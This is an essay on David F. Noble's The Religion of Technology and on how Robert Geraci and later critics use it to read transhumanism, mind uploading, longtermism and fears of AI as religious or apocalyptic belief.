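# How critics of transhumanism and AI risk use David F. Noble's The Religion of Technology

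## What Noble argued about religion, technology and AI

*The Religion of Technology* is a history of Western technology by the American historian David F. Noble, which Knopf published in September 1997. Noble argued that Christian hopes of salvation have inspired Western inventors and engineers for about a thousand years, and that the same hopes still motivate many who profess no religion. One chapter covers artificial intelligence. Later writers have used his history, or one like it, to explain why some people expect to live forever inside computers and why others expect machines to overthrow humanity, often with the aim of discrediting those expectations.

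Such arguments tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs separate support: that beliefs about AI developed from religious ones, that they are themselves religious, and that they are therefore false. A belief can develop from a religious one and no longer be religious at all, much as chemistry developed partly from alchemy. Calling a belief religious also doesn't settle whether it is true.

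Before *The Religion of Technology* appeared in 1997, readers knew Noble (1945–2010) chiefly as a critic of industrial automation. In *Forces of Production* (1984), he argued that American industry adopted numerical control, in which coded instructions steer a machine tool, because the military preferred it and paid for it, although it had no clear economic advantage over a simpler rival. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial in the journal *Technology and Culture*, he then turned from Marxist accounts of who controls machines to an older approach, the history of ideas. *The Religion of Technology* belongs to that later period and examines what technologists believed.

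### From the monasteries to Francis Bacon

Noble's account begins with the Fall. In Genesis, God makes Adam in his own image and gives him dominion over the earth, and Adam's sin spoils both gifts. Early medieval Christians did not think this could be remedied by what they called the useful or mechanical arts, crafts such as milling, building and metalwork. According to George Scialabba's summary of Noble in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, they saw those arts as a distraction from the spirit or, at best, a comfort to fallen people.

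Noble traces the change to the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who worked at the court of Charles the Bald. Erigena taught that knowledge of the arts was part of Adam's original endowment and that the Fall had only obscured it, so people could recover some of their likeness to God by studying and practising the arts. Felix Stalder, in his review *The Religion of Technology*, quotes Noble's summary of the doctrine, that the arts are "man's links with the Divine, their cultivation a means of salvation". Monks had until then withdrawn from the world to come nearer to God, and now they could also do so by working on it. Noble connects this teaching with the Benedictine monasteries, whose monks took up windmills, watermills, clocks and metal forges, and with Hugh of St Victor, a canon in twelfth-century Paris who also held that the mechanical arts help to restore the divine likeness.

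Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot from Calabria, shifted attention from a past perfection to a future one. He divided history into three ages, one for each person of the Trinity. The age of the Father covered the Old Testament period, and the age of the Son began with Christ. He expected an age of the Holy Spirit to begin soon, in which people would understand God directly and live in peace. Joachim's scheme is a form of eschatology, or teaching about the last things, such as the end of history, judgment and salvation. It is also a form of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming age of perfection on earth.

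The reviewer for The New York Review of Books complained in 1998 that Noble had neglected the difference between millenarianism and apocalypticism, the belief that the present world will soon be overturned and replaced by a better one. The two often go together, but a Christian who expects the Last Judgment next year has little reason to improve a watermill, while one who expects a long golden age on earth may well want to prepare for it.

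Noble's central medieval figure is Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century Franciscan scholar, because he combined Erigena and Hugh's idea that the arts restore a lost perfection with Joachim's idea that a new age was near. In a passage quoted in *Revisiting "The Religion of Technology"*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, Noble says Bacon saw invention both as preparation for the coming kingdom and as a sign that it was close. Bacon also thought the arts would help Christians withstand Antichrist. In Noble's account, a new device could from then on count as progress toward the coming kingdom.

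The scientists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries inherited this outlook. Francis Bacon, the English statesman whom Noble treats as the prophet of modern science, wanted knowledge that people could use for "the relief of man's estate", by which he meant repairing the material damage of the Fall, including the loss of Adam's dominion over nature. His followers around Samuel Hartlib, an émigré in London, regarded each conquest of nature as a step towards the millennium. They could cite Daniel 12:4, which contemporaries read as a prophecy that knowledge would increase before the end.

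Noble then argues that this hope survived into a less devout age, in large part through the Freemasons. In his account, they helped found the École Polytechnique in Paris and shaped the engineering profession in Britain and the United States. Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, expected science to regenerate mankind. The American novelist Edward Bellamy used the language of redemption to describe a technological utopia in the year 2000.

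### Four modern technologies

The second half of the book deals with atomic weapons, spaceflight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering, which Noble called "technologies of transcendence". Penguin Random House lists "Armageddon" and "The Ascent of the Saints" among the titles of the chapters on them.

The space chapter has the most direct evidence. The crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis in a planned broadcast on Christmas Eve 1968, and Edwin Aldrin took communion on the Moon the following year. Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for the Nazis and then for the United States, became a born-again Christian. Alex Trotter (1998) writes, in a review also titled *The Religion of Technology*, that von Braun spoke of taking the gospel to other worlds. In genetics, Noble could point to Francis Collins, the director of the Human Genome Project, who belonged to an association of evangelical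 scientists.

Elsewhere Noble's evidence was names and figures of speech. Robert Oppenheimer took the code name of the first atomic test, Trinity, from a poem by John Donne, and a founder of the genome project spoke of a "vision of the grail". As reviewers noted, a code name or a stock metaphor is much weaker evidence of a person's beliefs than Aldrin's communion.

### The chapter on artificial intelligence

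Noble called this chapter "The Immortal Mind" and began it with René Descartes, three centuries before the digital computer. Descartes saw the mind as a gift from heaven and the body as a hindrance to it, and he believed that thinking without the body was possible and desirable. If so, someone might find a way to free the mind from the body. George Boole, a nineteenth-century mathematician, expressed reasoning as algebra, which later supplied the logic of digital computers. He was intensely religious and thought that studying how the mind works brought people closer to God.

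Once people could write thought down as rules, a machine could in principle follow them, and early AI aimed to copy human thinking in this way. Its pioneers came to it from war work. Alan Turing had broken German ciphers, and John von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb. Marvin Minsky, whom Noble presents as the foremost promoter of AI, worked for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which wanted fast computer simulation of human thought. Noble reports this military funding openly, which raises the question of how much of the work needed a religious motive.

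The ambition soon grew from copying human thought to surpassing it. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who taught at MIT, named three great events in the history of the universe: its creation, the appearance of life and the advent of artificial intelligence. Minsky had practical reasons for wanting to surpass humans. In his 1994 essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, he argued that ageing is probably inevitable in all living organisms, so medicine could postpone decline but not prevent it. His remedy, reprinted in the Afflictor blog post *Such A Future Cannot Be Realized Through Biology*, was to build replacement bodies and brains. He noted that events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells, so designers could make "mind-children" that think a million times faster than people do.

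This leads easily to the idea of freeing the mind from the body altogether by copying it into a computer. The proposal is now called mind uploading, though Noble's sources spoke of "downloading". Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw it as a defence against death, since a person could keep spare copies in different places. "With enough dispersed copies, our permanent death would be unlikely," he wrote, in a line that Stalder quotes from the chapter.

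Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, gave Noble his most explicit link to Christianity. According to The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, Crevier cited the Judeo-Christian tradition and argued that belief in survival after death is compatible with the view that the mind arises from physical processes. The mind needs only some material support, he argued, and a machine might provide it. Noble summed this up with a joke, "Christ was resurrected in a new body; why not a machine?" The joke is fair to Crevier, who drew the comparison with religion himself. But Crevier's idea of moving the mind into different matter fits awkwardly with the chapter's starting point, Descartes's wish for the mind to do without matter.

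Noble found related aspirations in Danny Hillis, a designer of parallel supercomputers, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He wrote that such longings were "common" in the AI community. The theme was still prominent when he lectured on the book at Seattle University in 1998. A listener's notes, Speed of Creativity's *religion of technology* (2005), record a quotation about downloading minds into machines to achieve "a rightful immortality".

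The chapter ends with the idea of a successor species. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", a phrase quoted in the epigraph of The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) wrote that human DNA took billions of years to develop by blind chance, and that learning is a faster kind of evolution. He imagined a civilisation spreading out from the sun and turning lifeless matter into mind until the whole universe thinks. Researchers in artificial life, who try to make computer programs or machines that reproduce and evolve, had similar hopes on a smaller scale. One told an interviewer that he felt like God to the universes he created. NASA had set up a team in 1980 to study self-reproducing machines.

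The hope for personal immortality can conflict with the hope for a successor species. A person who uploads their mind expects to survive, but in *Mind Children* machines replace the human race. Moravec softened the conflict by calling the machines children. Most of the people Noble quotes looked forward to being replaced, or at least wrote as if they did.

### "Literally and historically"

Noble knew that readers would take his title for a figure of speech, so he explained in his introduction that he meant it "literally and historically". He argued that modern technology and Christianity grew up together, and that as a result the technological enterprise "has been and remains suffused ...". He did not mean that technology is like religion because it inspires awe and devotion, or that it has become a new, secular religion with its own clergy, rituals and articles of faith. The Frailest Thing's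 *The Religion of Technology* quotes the passage at length.

This commits him to more than an analogy would. A writer can show that AI research resembles a church by pointing to some likenesses, but Noble has to show that people held the religious hope, passed it on and acted on it. For Boole or von Braun he can name the beliefs. The AI researchers of his own day are harder to fit into this account because most of them, as he admitted, were professed agnostics or atheists. He answered that for many technologists the religious compulsion is "largely unconscious, obscured by a secularized vocabulary". That saves the thesis but gives "literally" an odd meaning, since a person can then carry on a religious enterprise while sincerely denying every religious belief.

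Much later writing drops the distinction. The media scholar Ian Bogost, for example, suggested that people replace the word "algorithm" with "God" and see whether the meaning changes. He also called computers idols. The Frailest Thing observes that this is a good rhetorical device, whereas Noble sought a historical connection. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular writing that promises superhuman machines and immortality through uploading. His comparison with ancient apocalypses does not depend on Noble's thousand-year history of engineers. A critic who says that AI enthusiasts have prophets and a scripture is making the kind of claim that Noble disowned, and cannot cite Noble's history as proof of it.

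### What Noble wanted, and what he could not have addressed

Noble's complaint against the religion of technology was political. He wrote that modern technologies have failed to meet basic human needs because their makers were really trying to transcend those needs, "inspired more by prophets than by profits". He also thought that the promise of perfection was never meant for everyone, and that technologists absorbed in it did not see, or did not care, what governments and companies did with their work. Quoting another historian, he said that technology cannot deliver total salvation. But his main objection to uploading is that it draws talent and money away from the living, which would be true even if uploading worked.

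Noble hoped to turn human abilities towards "more worldly and humane ends". Trotter sympathised but found him vague about what those ends were and how to reach them. Noble was clearer that he did not want to give up technology. In a later book he remarked that a critic of technology is no more against technology than a film critic is against films.

Critics now use Noble's book against several ideas that were new or did not yet exist when it was published in 1997. Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and weak intellect, already had a small following. So did the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee, but its best-known advocate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did not publish *The Age of Spiritual Machines* until 1999. The philosopher Nick Bostrom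 set out the concept of existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, in 2002. The word "longtermism", for the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, appeared about twenty years after Noble's book.

Noble therefore had no organised field of AI risk to discuss, and no body of argument that a machine successor would be a catastrophe. He did describe an AI researcher, Fredkin, who prepared for the end of the world, but the danger was nuclear war. The Los Angeles Times' *Of God and the Machine* recounts from the book that Fredkin built a refuge in the Caribbean.

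## Robert Geraci's account of AI promises as apocalyptic belief

Geraci began publishing on robotics and religion in 2006, nine years after Noble's book, and he came to the subject without Noble's political complaint. In TheoFantastique's interview *Robert Geraci*, he said he had wanted to write a dissertation on religion, science and art. He chose robotics because it seemed fun, and he found "clear religious systems" in a cursory look at the popular books on it.

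Geraci's main texts are four of those books, Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* (1999) and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He compared them with Jewish and Christian writings from about two thousand years ago, first in an article, *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), and then in a book with the same main title (2010). For the book he also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life.

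### The four parts

Geraci's 2008 article names three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Later versions add dualism and list it first. Geraci and Robinson (2019) describe all four features in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. Believers see the universe as split between two opposed sides. They feel alienated because the wrong side is dominant, they look forward to a new world in which the right side has won, and they expect to change into beings who can live in it.

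Ancient apocalyptic writing is dualistic. In 4 Ezra, a Jewish work written some decades after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE, an angel tells Ezra that God made two worlds, the present one and one to come. In Revelation, God opposes Satan, who holds power on earth for now. Geraci reads Moravec and Kurzweil as setting mind against body, machine against biology, and software against hardware.

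Ezra expresses his alienation as a complaint, asking why God has let Babylon rule over Zion when the Babylonians behave no better than its people. Moravec complains that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thinking. He wrote that the worst thing about a death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function".

The new world in Revelation comes in two stages. Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years, and then God makes a new heaven and a new earth, where nobody dies. Geraci finds both stages in Moravec. First, robots do the work while people enjoy a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to Eden. Then machine minds replace biological life and spread through space in what Moravec called a "Mind Fire". Kurzweil describes the same event as the universe waking up.

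People must be changed before they can enter either new world. Paul told the Corinthians that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, and that the dead would rise imperishable while the living would be changed in an instant. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts, people change by uploading their minds. The uploaded mind starts out in a robot but can later leave it, since in a virtual environment, Kurzweil wrote, "a virtual body will do just fine". Both men also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them closely enough to reproduce their pattern of mind. They hold that a person is such a pattern, so the simulation would be the person.

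The ancient apocalyptic writers were sure of their predictions because they believed God had planned the events. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) argues that Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns takes the place of God's plan. According to this law, orderly systems such as technology grow exponentially. Kurzweil treats Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as one instance of it.

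Geraci's comparison works best for the new world and the new bodies, where the likeness is detailed, and less well for dualism. Apocalyptic texts oppose good to evil and this age to the next, but not usually mind to body. Paul expected to have a body in the kingdom, though a "spiritual" one. Contempt for the body is closer to Descartes, with whom Noble began his AI chapter, or to the Gnostics, ancient religious groups who tended to see matter as a prison and knowledge as the way out. The theologian Ted Peters describes transhumanism's assumptions as implicitly Gnostic. If he is right, part of what Geraci calls apocalyptic comes from a different tradition.

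The four parts also leave out the Last Judgment, which takes up much of both Revelation and 4 Ezra. Moravec and Kurzweil do not predict that anyone will be damned. Not all the writers Geraci groups with them expect the same ending. Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

Geraci's account concerns promises about AI. In ordinary speech, "apocalyptic" refers to catastrophe, so a warning that machines may kill everyone is apocalyptic in that sense whether or not anyone expects a better world afterwards. Geraci and Robinson note this popular meaning and also the scholarly one, in which an apocalypse is a text that reports a divine revelation. The four-part pattern was designed to describe Moravec's hopes, so a critic who applies it to fears of AI has to show that those fears also include the new world and the transformed beings.

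### What Geraci takes from Noble

Geraci relied very little on Noble to make this comparison. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* mentions him only in an endnote, where Geraci writes that Western technologists did not always hide the sacred and cites Noble on Christian millenarianism and the desire to regain Adam's perfection. Geraci and Robinson's short history of the field does not mention him. Geraci (2024) gives Noble a much larger role in *Religion among Robots*, writing that he "has shown" that the fusion of religious categories with scientific development in Apocalyptic AI goes back to medieval Europe and belongs to a larger religion of technology.

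Noble traces a belief from one person to the next, from Erigena through the monasteries to the two Bacons and eventually to Moravec. Geraci instead compares two groups of texts written some nineteen centuries apart and lists what they have in common. His comparison could be accurate even if the earlier texts had no influence on the later ones.

But Geraci also makes claims about where these ideas came from. He wrote in 2010 that beliefs in uploading "are the result of" pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs, and in 2024 that the idea of a radical break leading to immortality in robot bodies is borrowed from Christianity. Similarities alone can't establish that. His explanation is that apocalyptic Christianity is so strong in the United States that it persists even among Americans who have left their churches. This is plausible, and it doesn't require a succession of religious engineers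 to have passed the idea down. But in the 2010 article he doesn't trace how Moravec or Kurzweil came by the idea, and he concedes that nobody could have predicted from studying ancient Christianity that people would wish to upload their minds.

Geraci presumably came to rely on Noble's history because it seemed to fill the gap. But the history is weakest on the professed atheists of modern AI, where Geraci needs it most, and "has shown" is too strong for that last step.

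*Religion among Robots* also contains a rival explanation, although Geraci does not present it as one. He discusses a 1985 theory by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge, in which people trade with one another for what they lack and invent gods to provide what no person can, such as immortality. Geraci reasons that if people lose confidence in the gods, they will look elsewhere for immortality, most obviously to science. He admits that the theory may be wildly inaccurate about the origin of religion but thinks it fits the present perfectly. If it does, the resemblance between Paul and Moravec need not be inherited, since both wanted not to die and each turned to the most powerful thing he believed in.

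### How many people believe it

Geraci also ran a survey to find out how far these ideas had spread, which the website robots.net and others promoted. He found that 30 percent of the robotics enthusiasts who responded had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, most often by Moravec or Kurzweil, though these readers did not necessarily believe what they read. His 2010 article does not give the number of respondents. Because they chose to take part, the figure may not hold for hobbyists in general, let alone for professionals.

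At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, however, many people told Geraci that the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil had never come up in their conversations. Many of the older professors knew Moravec, and many had read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after he left, and quite a few knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci found it odd that the apocalyptic imagination had such a low profile "despite permeating many robotics communities". A simpler explanation is that it had not spread very far in this one. Geraci himself says that such beliefs have no bearing on the details of robotics research.

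Some of Geraci's other evidence concerns the attention the movement received. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of more than 385,000, ran a special report on the Singularity. Most of the contributors thought it was a long way off or impossible, and two essays defended it. Geraci takes the report as proof that engineers had begun to treat the movement seriously. He reasons in the same way about novelists. In Charles Stross's fiction, selfish machines use uploaded human minds as currency, but Geraci thinks even unflattering stories like these make the promises familiar. He may be right, but this reasoning counts both hostile and friendly treatments as evidence of the movement's influence, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence against that influence.

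The policy evidence is better because it includes believers with some power over funding. Bainbridge, the sociologist behind the exchange theory, was a programme director at the US National Science Foundation. He was also a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which aimed to make mind uploading possible. He expected technology to drive out religion by replacing its imagined rewards with real ones. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003. Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on the field, but he does not separate hopes of transcending biology from the ordinary hope of new industries. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found on a NASA site in California with money from Google, received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

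### The comparison with Japan

If American expectations of robots owe something to Christianity, expectations should differ in a country with other religions. Geraci tests this by looking at Japan. In Shinto, rocks, rivers and manufactured things can all hold *kami*, a spiritual power much like what Western traditions call the sacred. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton resembling a Buddhist sculpture to celebrate the emperor's accession, and in 1928 some visitors prayed to it.

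The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a Buddha. Journalists often repeat the remark, but Geraci points out that it is a weaker claim than it seems, because in Mori's Buddhism everything has the Buddha-nature. Mori also denied that anyone could be sure a robot would ever become conscious. None of this involves escaping the body or the present world coming to an end. Geraci says the Japanese welcome robots into the world as it is.

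Geraci's contrast between the United States and Japan shows that Apocalyptic AI isn't the only way to join robots to religion, but it is weak evidence that religion causes the difference. He compares American books about the far future with Japanese rituals for machines that people already had. A fairer test would compare Japanese futurists with American ones. In *Religion among Robots*, he later attributes Japan's standing as a "robot nation" to great effort by officials, scientists and companies, and mentions the ageing population and the post-war economy, though he still thinks religious history helped. He also notes there that Apocalyptic AI has spread from the United States to other countries, so people in quite different religious surroundings can evidently adopt it.

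### Whether transhumanism is a religion

Geraci calls transhumanist groups religious, although they generally describe themselves as philosophical or scientific. He uses a definition by David Chidester, a historian of religions, who describes religion as "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition requires no god or worship. Transhumanists fit it because they try to work out what people are and should become by reference to superhuman states that they think technology can bring about.

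Chidester's definition of religion also covers much else. Animal rights campaigners negotiate the boundary of the human too, and scholars have used his approach to find religion in Coca-Cola's branding. A definition this wide may help scholars notice similarities, but applying it to transhumanism reveals little about what transhumanists believe or how well they have reasoned.

Boris Rähme, a researcher at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy, doubts that calling transhumanism a religion is philosophically justified. According to Geraci (2020), in *A Hydra-Logical Approach*, Rähme would rather call it an ideology, and thinks it is no more a science than a religion. Neyhart (2022), in *Book Review*, summarises a chapter in which Rähme argues that transhumanism can look like a merger of religion and technology or like one replacing the other, depending on how one defines the terms. Rähme adds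 that most transhumanists do not consider their movement a religion.

Geraci replies that transhumanists' denial that they are religious doesn't settle the question, because some people whose practices scholars class as religious also reject the word. He sees no reason to treat transhumanism as a special case, since every tradition raises problems of definition. He argues that if "religion" means anything, promises of godlike machines and immortal minds are religious. He proposes thinking of such movements as hydras rather than sorting them into categories. Each has a single body with religious, scientific and technological heads, which may work together or against each other.

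Geraci is right that transhumanists' denials don't settle whether their movement is religious, but he still has to show that the label fits. His argument from the content of their beliefs is stronger, since few ideologies offer eternal life, but it applies only to the transhumanists who offer it. The philosopher Russell Blackford, writing for the IEET, a think tank that Geraci counts among the transhumanist groups, complained that critics conflate the movement with ideas that are controversial inside it, such as uploading and inevitable progress. He had Peters in mind, but the complaint also applies to Geraci, who describes Apocalyptic AI as one strand of transhumanism and then concludes that transhumanism as a whole "must be considered a religious movement". Someone who wants a drug that slows ageing but expects nothing from the Singularity is a transhumanist by the usual definition, and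 "ideology" describes that person's views better than "religion" does.

Others have looked for a term in between. Tirosh-Samuelson uses "secularist faith" in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*. Horváth and Lovász, in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, return to "religion" but, following the psychologist William James, define it by experiences that shape a person's identity, such as transcendence. Rähme (2025), in *Religious studies approaches to the intersection of artificial intelligence and religion*, prefers "formations analogous to religion", a category in which Heidelberg University's *Theoretical Approaches Formations analogous to Religion* also places romantic love and consumerism. Calling something analogous to religion is a weaker claim than Noble made when he said that he meant his title literally.

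These writers mostly agree about what transhumanists believe and do. They disagree about which features something must have for scholars to call it a religion, so new facts about Kurzweil would not settle the dispute.

### Peters's objection and Geraci's neutrality

Peters objects instead to the word "apocalyptic". He argues that Moravec and Kurzweil cannot be truly apocalyptic because of their high social status. His argument reflects a common view of apocalypses as the literature of powerless people who look to God to overthrow rulers they can't overthrow themselves. Kurzweil, by contrast, has founded companies and addressed Congress. Geraci replies in *A Hydra-Logical Approach* that even in the ancient world, not every community that scholars might call apocalyptic lived on the margins of society.

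That reply rules out social status as a requirement, but the writers still object to different things. Ezra protests against an injustice, and Moravec against having a body that wears out. Geraci can call both of them alienated only by using the word so broadly that it covers almost anyone who dislikes the thought of dying. In the same 2020 article, Geraci acknowledges another criticism, made by Syed Mustafa Ali in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019), that he neglected race and colonialism, and says he has changed his approach in response.

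Geraci writes in *Religion among Robots* that he "neither support[s] nor reject[s]" the old and new promises of immortality he compares, and only wants to describe them. In a comment under the TheoFantastique interview, he called himself "agnostic on gods" and said that machines could, at least in theory, become persons. He credits the Apocalyptic AI authors with intellectual honesty, since Kurzweil openly calls his work a spiritual quest. His practical concern is that religious hopes may steer public money and debate without anyone noticing, which he says matters whether or not the predictions are accurate.

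Geraci's vocabulary is sometimes less neutral than his policy. In 2010 he borrowed another term from Chidester and called the Apocalyptic AI strand of transhumanism an "authentic fake", meaning a "fraudulent set of practices" that still has real religious effects, such as building communities and giving people a sense of transcendence. Readers could reasonably take "fraudulent" as a judgment. Later writers have also made the comparison without his reserve. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, cites Geraci's 2008 article in an opening passage about a broken world, a body bound to die and a mind trapped in matter, and calls the promise that technology will mend all three a "techno-utopian dream".

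## Noble's history turned against transhumanism, longtermism and fears of AI

Noble wrote about people who hoped that machines would save them. Today, many critics who cite him also criticize people who warn that machines may kill everyone, and they have had to extend his history to cover such warnings.

### Crusaders and existential risk

In 2019 Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University in Britain, started from a gap in Geraci's work. Geraci had cited Noble on the use of technology in the war against Antichrist, the great enemy Christians expected before the end of the world, but he never said who they thought that enemy was. Ali points out that Noble did. Joachim of Fiore identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who captured Jerusalem in 1187, as an Antichrist figure, and Martin Luther later said the same of the papacy. Ali also takes from Noble the point that Christopher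 Columbus shared Joachim's expectations and saw himself as a messianic figure who would help free Jerusalem from the infidels.

These details add an enemy to Noble's story, which was mainly about lost perfection. In Ali's account, Europeans formed a common identity by fighting Muslims in the Crusades and took it with them to the Americas, where "Christian", "European" and "white" came to mean much the same thing. He thinks any movement descended from Joachim, including Apocalyptic AI, carries some of this history of race and war.

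Ali connects that history to the present through what he calls White Crisis, the sense of threat that spreads among white people when others contest their dominance. His examples include Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920) and Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* (2017). He suggests that talk of existential risk expresses a similar anxiety. In his account, as people whom Europeans once ranked below humanity contest that ranking, transhumanists add a rank above humanity, which preserves the old distance between top and bottom. Ali calls this algorithmic racism, by which he means that the same hierarchy keeps returning under new labels, as an algorithm repeats its steps, not that software is biased.

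Ali's evidence is much better for the twelfth century than for the twenty-first. He cites other critics to show that the Apocalyptic AI movement is predominantly white, male and Western. He also mentions a 2017 article in the British edition of *Wired* about "Earth's Guardians" against existential threats, whose photograph showed six people, all white Europeans. A field's membership may explain whose fears get attention, but it doesn't show what those people are afraid of. To show that, Ali would need examples of people whose worry about AI grew out of worry about losing racial dominance, and he gives none. Human extinction would also be an odd way to picture the end of white supremacy, since most of the people it would kill are not white. The argument works better against human enhancement, which a rich minority could use to pull further ahead.

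Ali is careful to say that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism without being its only cause, and he allows that the strategy of preserving white dominance may be only rhetorical. But he concludes that the way to think about whether Apocalyptic AI is plausible is political and "not philosophical, theological, or scientific". Regardless of the history of Joachim and Columbus, whether engineers could lose control of a machine depends at least partly on the machine.

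Geraci's later admission that he had neglected race and colonialism doesn't commit him to Ali's view of existential risk.

### Silicon Valley's unrecognised religion

Journalists took up the comparison with religion after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Sigal Samuel published "Silicon Valley's vision for AI? It's religion, repackaged" in Vox on 7 September 2023. In the opening, which Queen Mary University of London's *Silicon Valley's vision for AI?* reproduces, she writes that most of the secular technologists building AI don't recognise the religious ideas they are recycling. Noble had said the same of the agnostic engineers he wrote about. Some of the field's founders did recognise the connection. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, lectured at Yale on science and religion and turned the lectures into *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), as Arc's *The deep spiritual history of AI*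 notes.

Samuel quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had written that much of the enthusiasm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match human problem-solving abilities, came from "misplaced religious impulses". Preaching Today, which supplies illustrations for sermons, reprints his remark along with Samuel's summary of the AI creed. In her summary, believers hold that life as we know it may end soon, so people need to bet on something that can save them, and should bet everything because the stakes are so high. That fits a company that races to build AGI in the belief that it will solve humanity's problems, but not people who agree that life as we know it may end soon and conclude that nobody should build AGI.

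Samuel also finds religion in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason and evidence to do the most good. In extracts from her essay made by the summarising bot AutoTL;DR, she lists its prophet-leaders, canonical texts, holidays and rituals, and its promotion of tithing. Many political parties also have revered founders, canonical texts and anniversaries. Noble had denied that he was describing a new religion of this kind. Greg Epstein, who trained as secular humanist clergy, describes one without qualification in *Tech Agnostic*, where he calls technology "the dominant religion of our time".

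Samuel's practical worry comes from Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who studies the ethics of military AI. Schwarz told her that treating something as sacred can enable harm. Schwarz's point is about how believers act, so it would hold even if their predictions about AI were accurate. Samuel has since discussed "AI successionism", the view that AI is humanity's rightful successor, on the podcast The Gray Area. Noble's chapter on AI ends with the same idea.

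### Manifest Destiny

*Making God*, a long essay that the data scientist Emily Gorcenski published in November 2023, says that Samuel "cites Noble and Kurzweil in many of the same ways" as the essay does. Gorcenski extends Noble's history to Manifest Destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that God meant the United States to spread across the continent. Technology made that expansion possible, and orators praised the railway as a magic power to which nature yielded. Gorcenski then finds the phrase in computing. Rudy Rucker, a mathematician and novelist, wrote that the "manifest destiny of mankind" was to pass life and intelligence on to the computer, a remark Noble also quotes in his AI chapter. The wording is striking, but it is a figure of speech, and Rucker may have meant no more by it than Oppenheimer did by the name Trinity.

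Gorcenski also tries to explain why the hope has lasted. In the early 1970s, the US Defense Department funded five years of speech-understanding research that missed its goals. The Lighthill Report of 1973 told the British government that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. She argues that after such failures, enthusiasts raised their ambitions, first to artificial life and then to superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. She compares them to doomsday cults that "double down" when a prophecy fails.

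The comparison works only if the failures continue. Gorcenski concedes that image-recognition systems made remarkable progress around 2012 and that ChatGPT was "frighteningly good". AI has also advanced a long way since she wrote that AGI was not close. Researchers who persist with a hard problem and then make progress on it don't much resemble a cult whose appointed date has passed.

Her treatment of longtermism is harsher. She says that longtermists weigh any present injustice against the enormous number of people who may live in the future, so the injustice always counts for less. She describes longtermism, effective altruism and fascism as variations on a saviour myth, in which a group sees itself as both the victim of a threat and the only one able to defeat it. She argues that technologists behave like a millenarian cult and so help the evangelical far right, but denies that she is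 calling everything she dislikes fascist. But the saviour pattern is so loose that doctors facing an epidemic could describe themselves in nearly the same terms.

Gorcenski also has a separate explanation for talk of extinction, based on commercial interests rather than religious history. She argues that AI companies can promise to avoid extinction at almost no cost, and that while regulators worry about it, they neglect unemployment, misinformation and discrimination.

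### Alignment as a theological problem

In 2026 The Immanent Frame, a site on religion and secularism published by the Social Science Research Council, ran a forum on AI. The forum grew out of a discussion of alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. In the forum's introduction, *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen call AI "the latest chapter" in the history of Noble's religion of technology. They complain, much as Noble did, that talk of a coming robot god diverts attention from the growing power of corporations, and that images such as "the cloud" hide the mines, cooling systems and undersea cables on which computing depends.

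They also trace Silicon Valley to a second, much more recent origin in the Californian counterculture of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and the Esalen Institute, a spiritual retreat. This account both continues and competes with Noble's history, since an engineer who learned about transcendence at Esalen need not have inherited the idea from Benedictine monks. Their most direct evidence is the investor Peter Thiel, who has lectured on the Antichrist and draws on the book of Revelation. Thiel uses religion openly, as Aldrin did when he took communion on the Moon, so nobody has to infer it from secular language.

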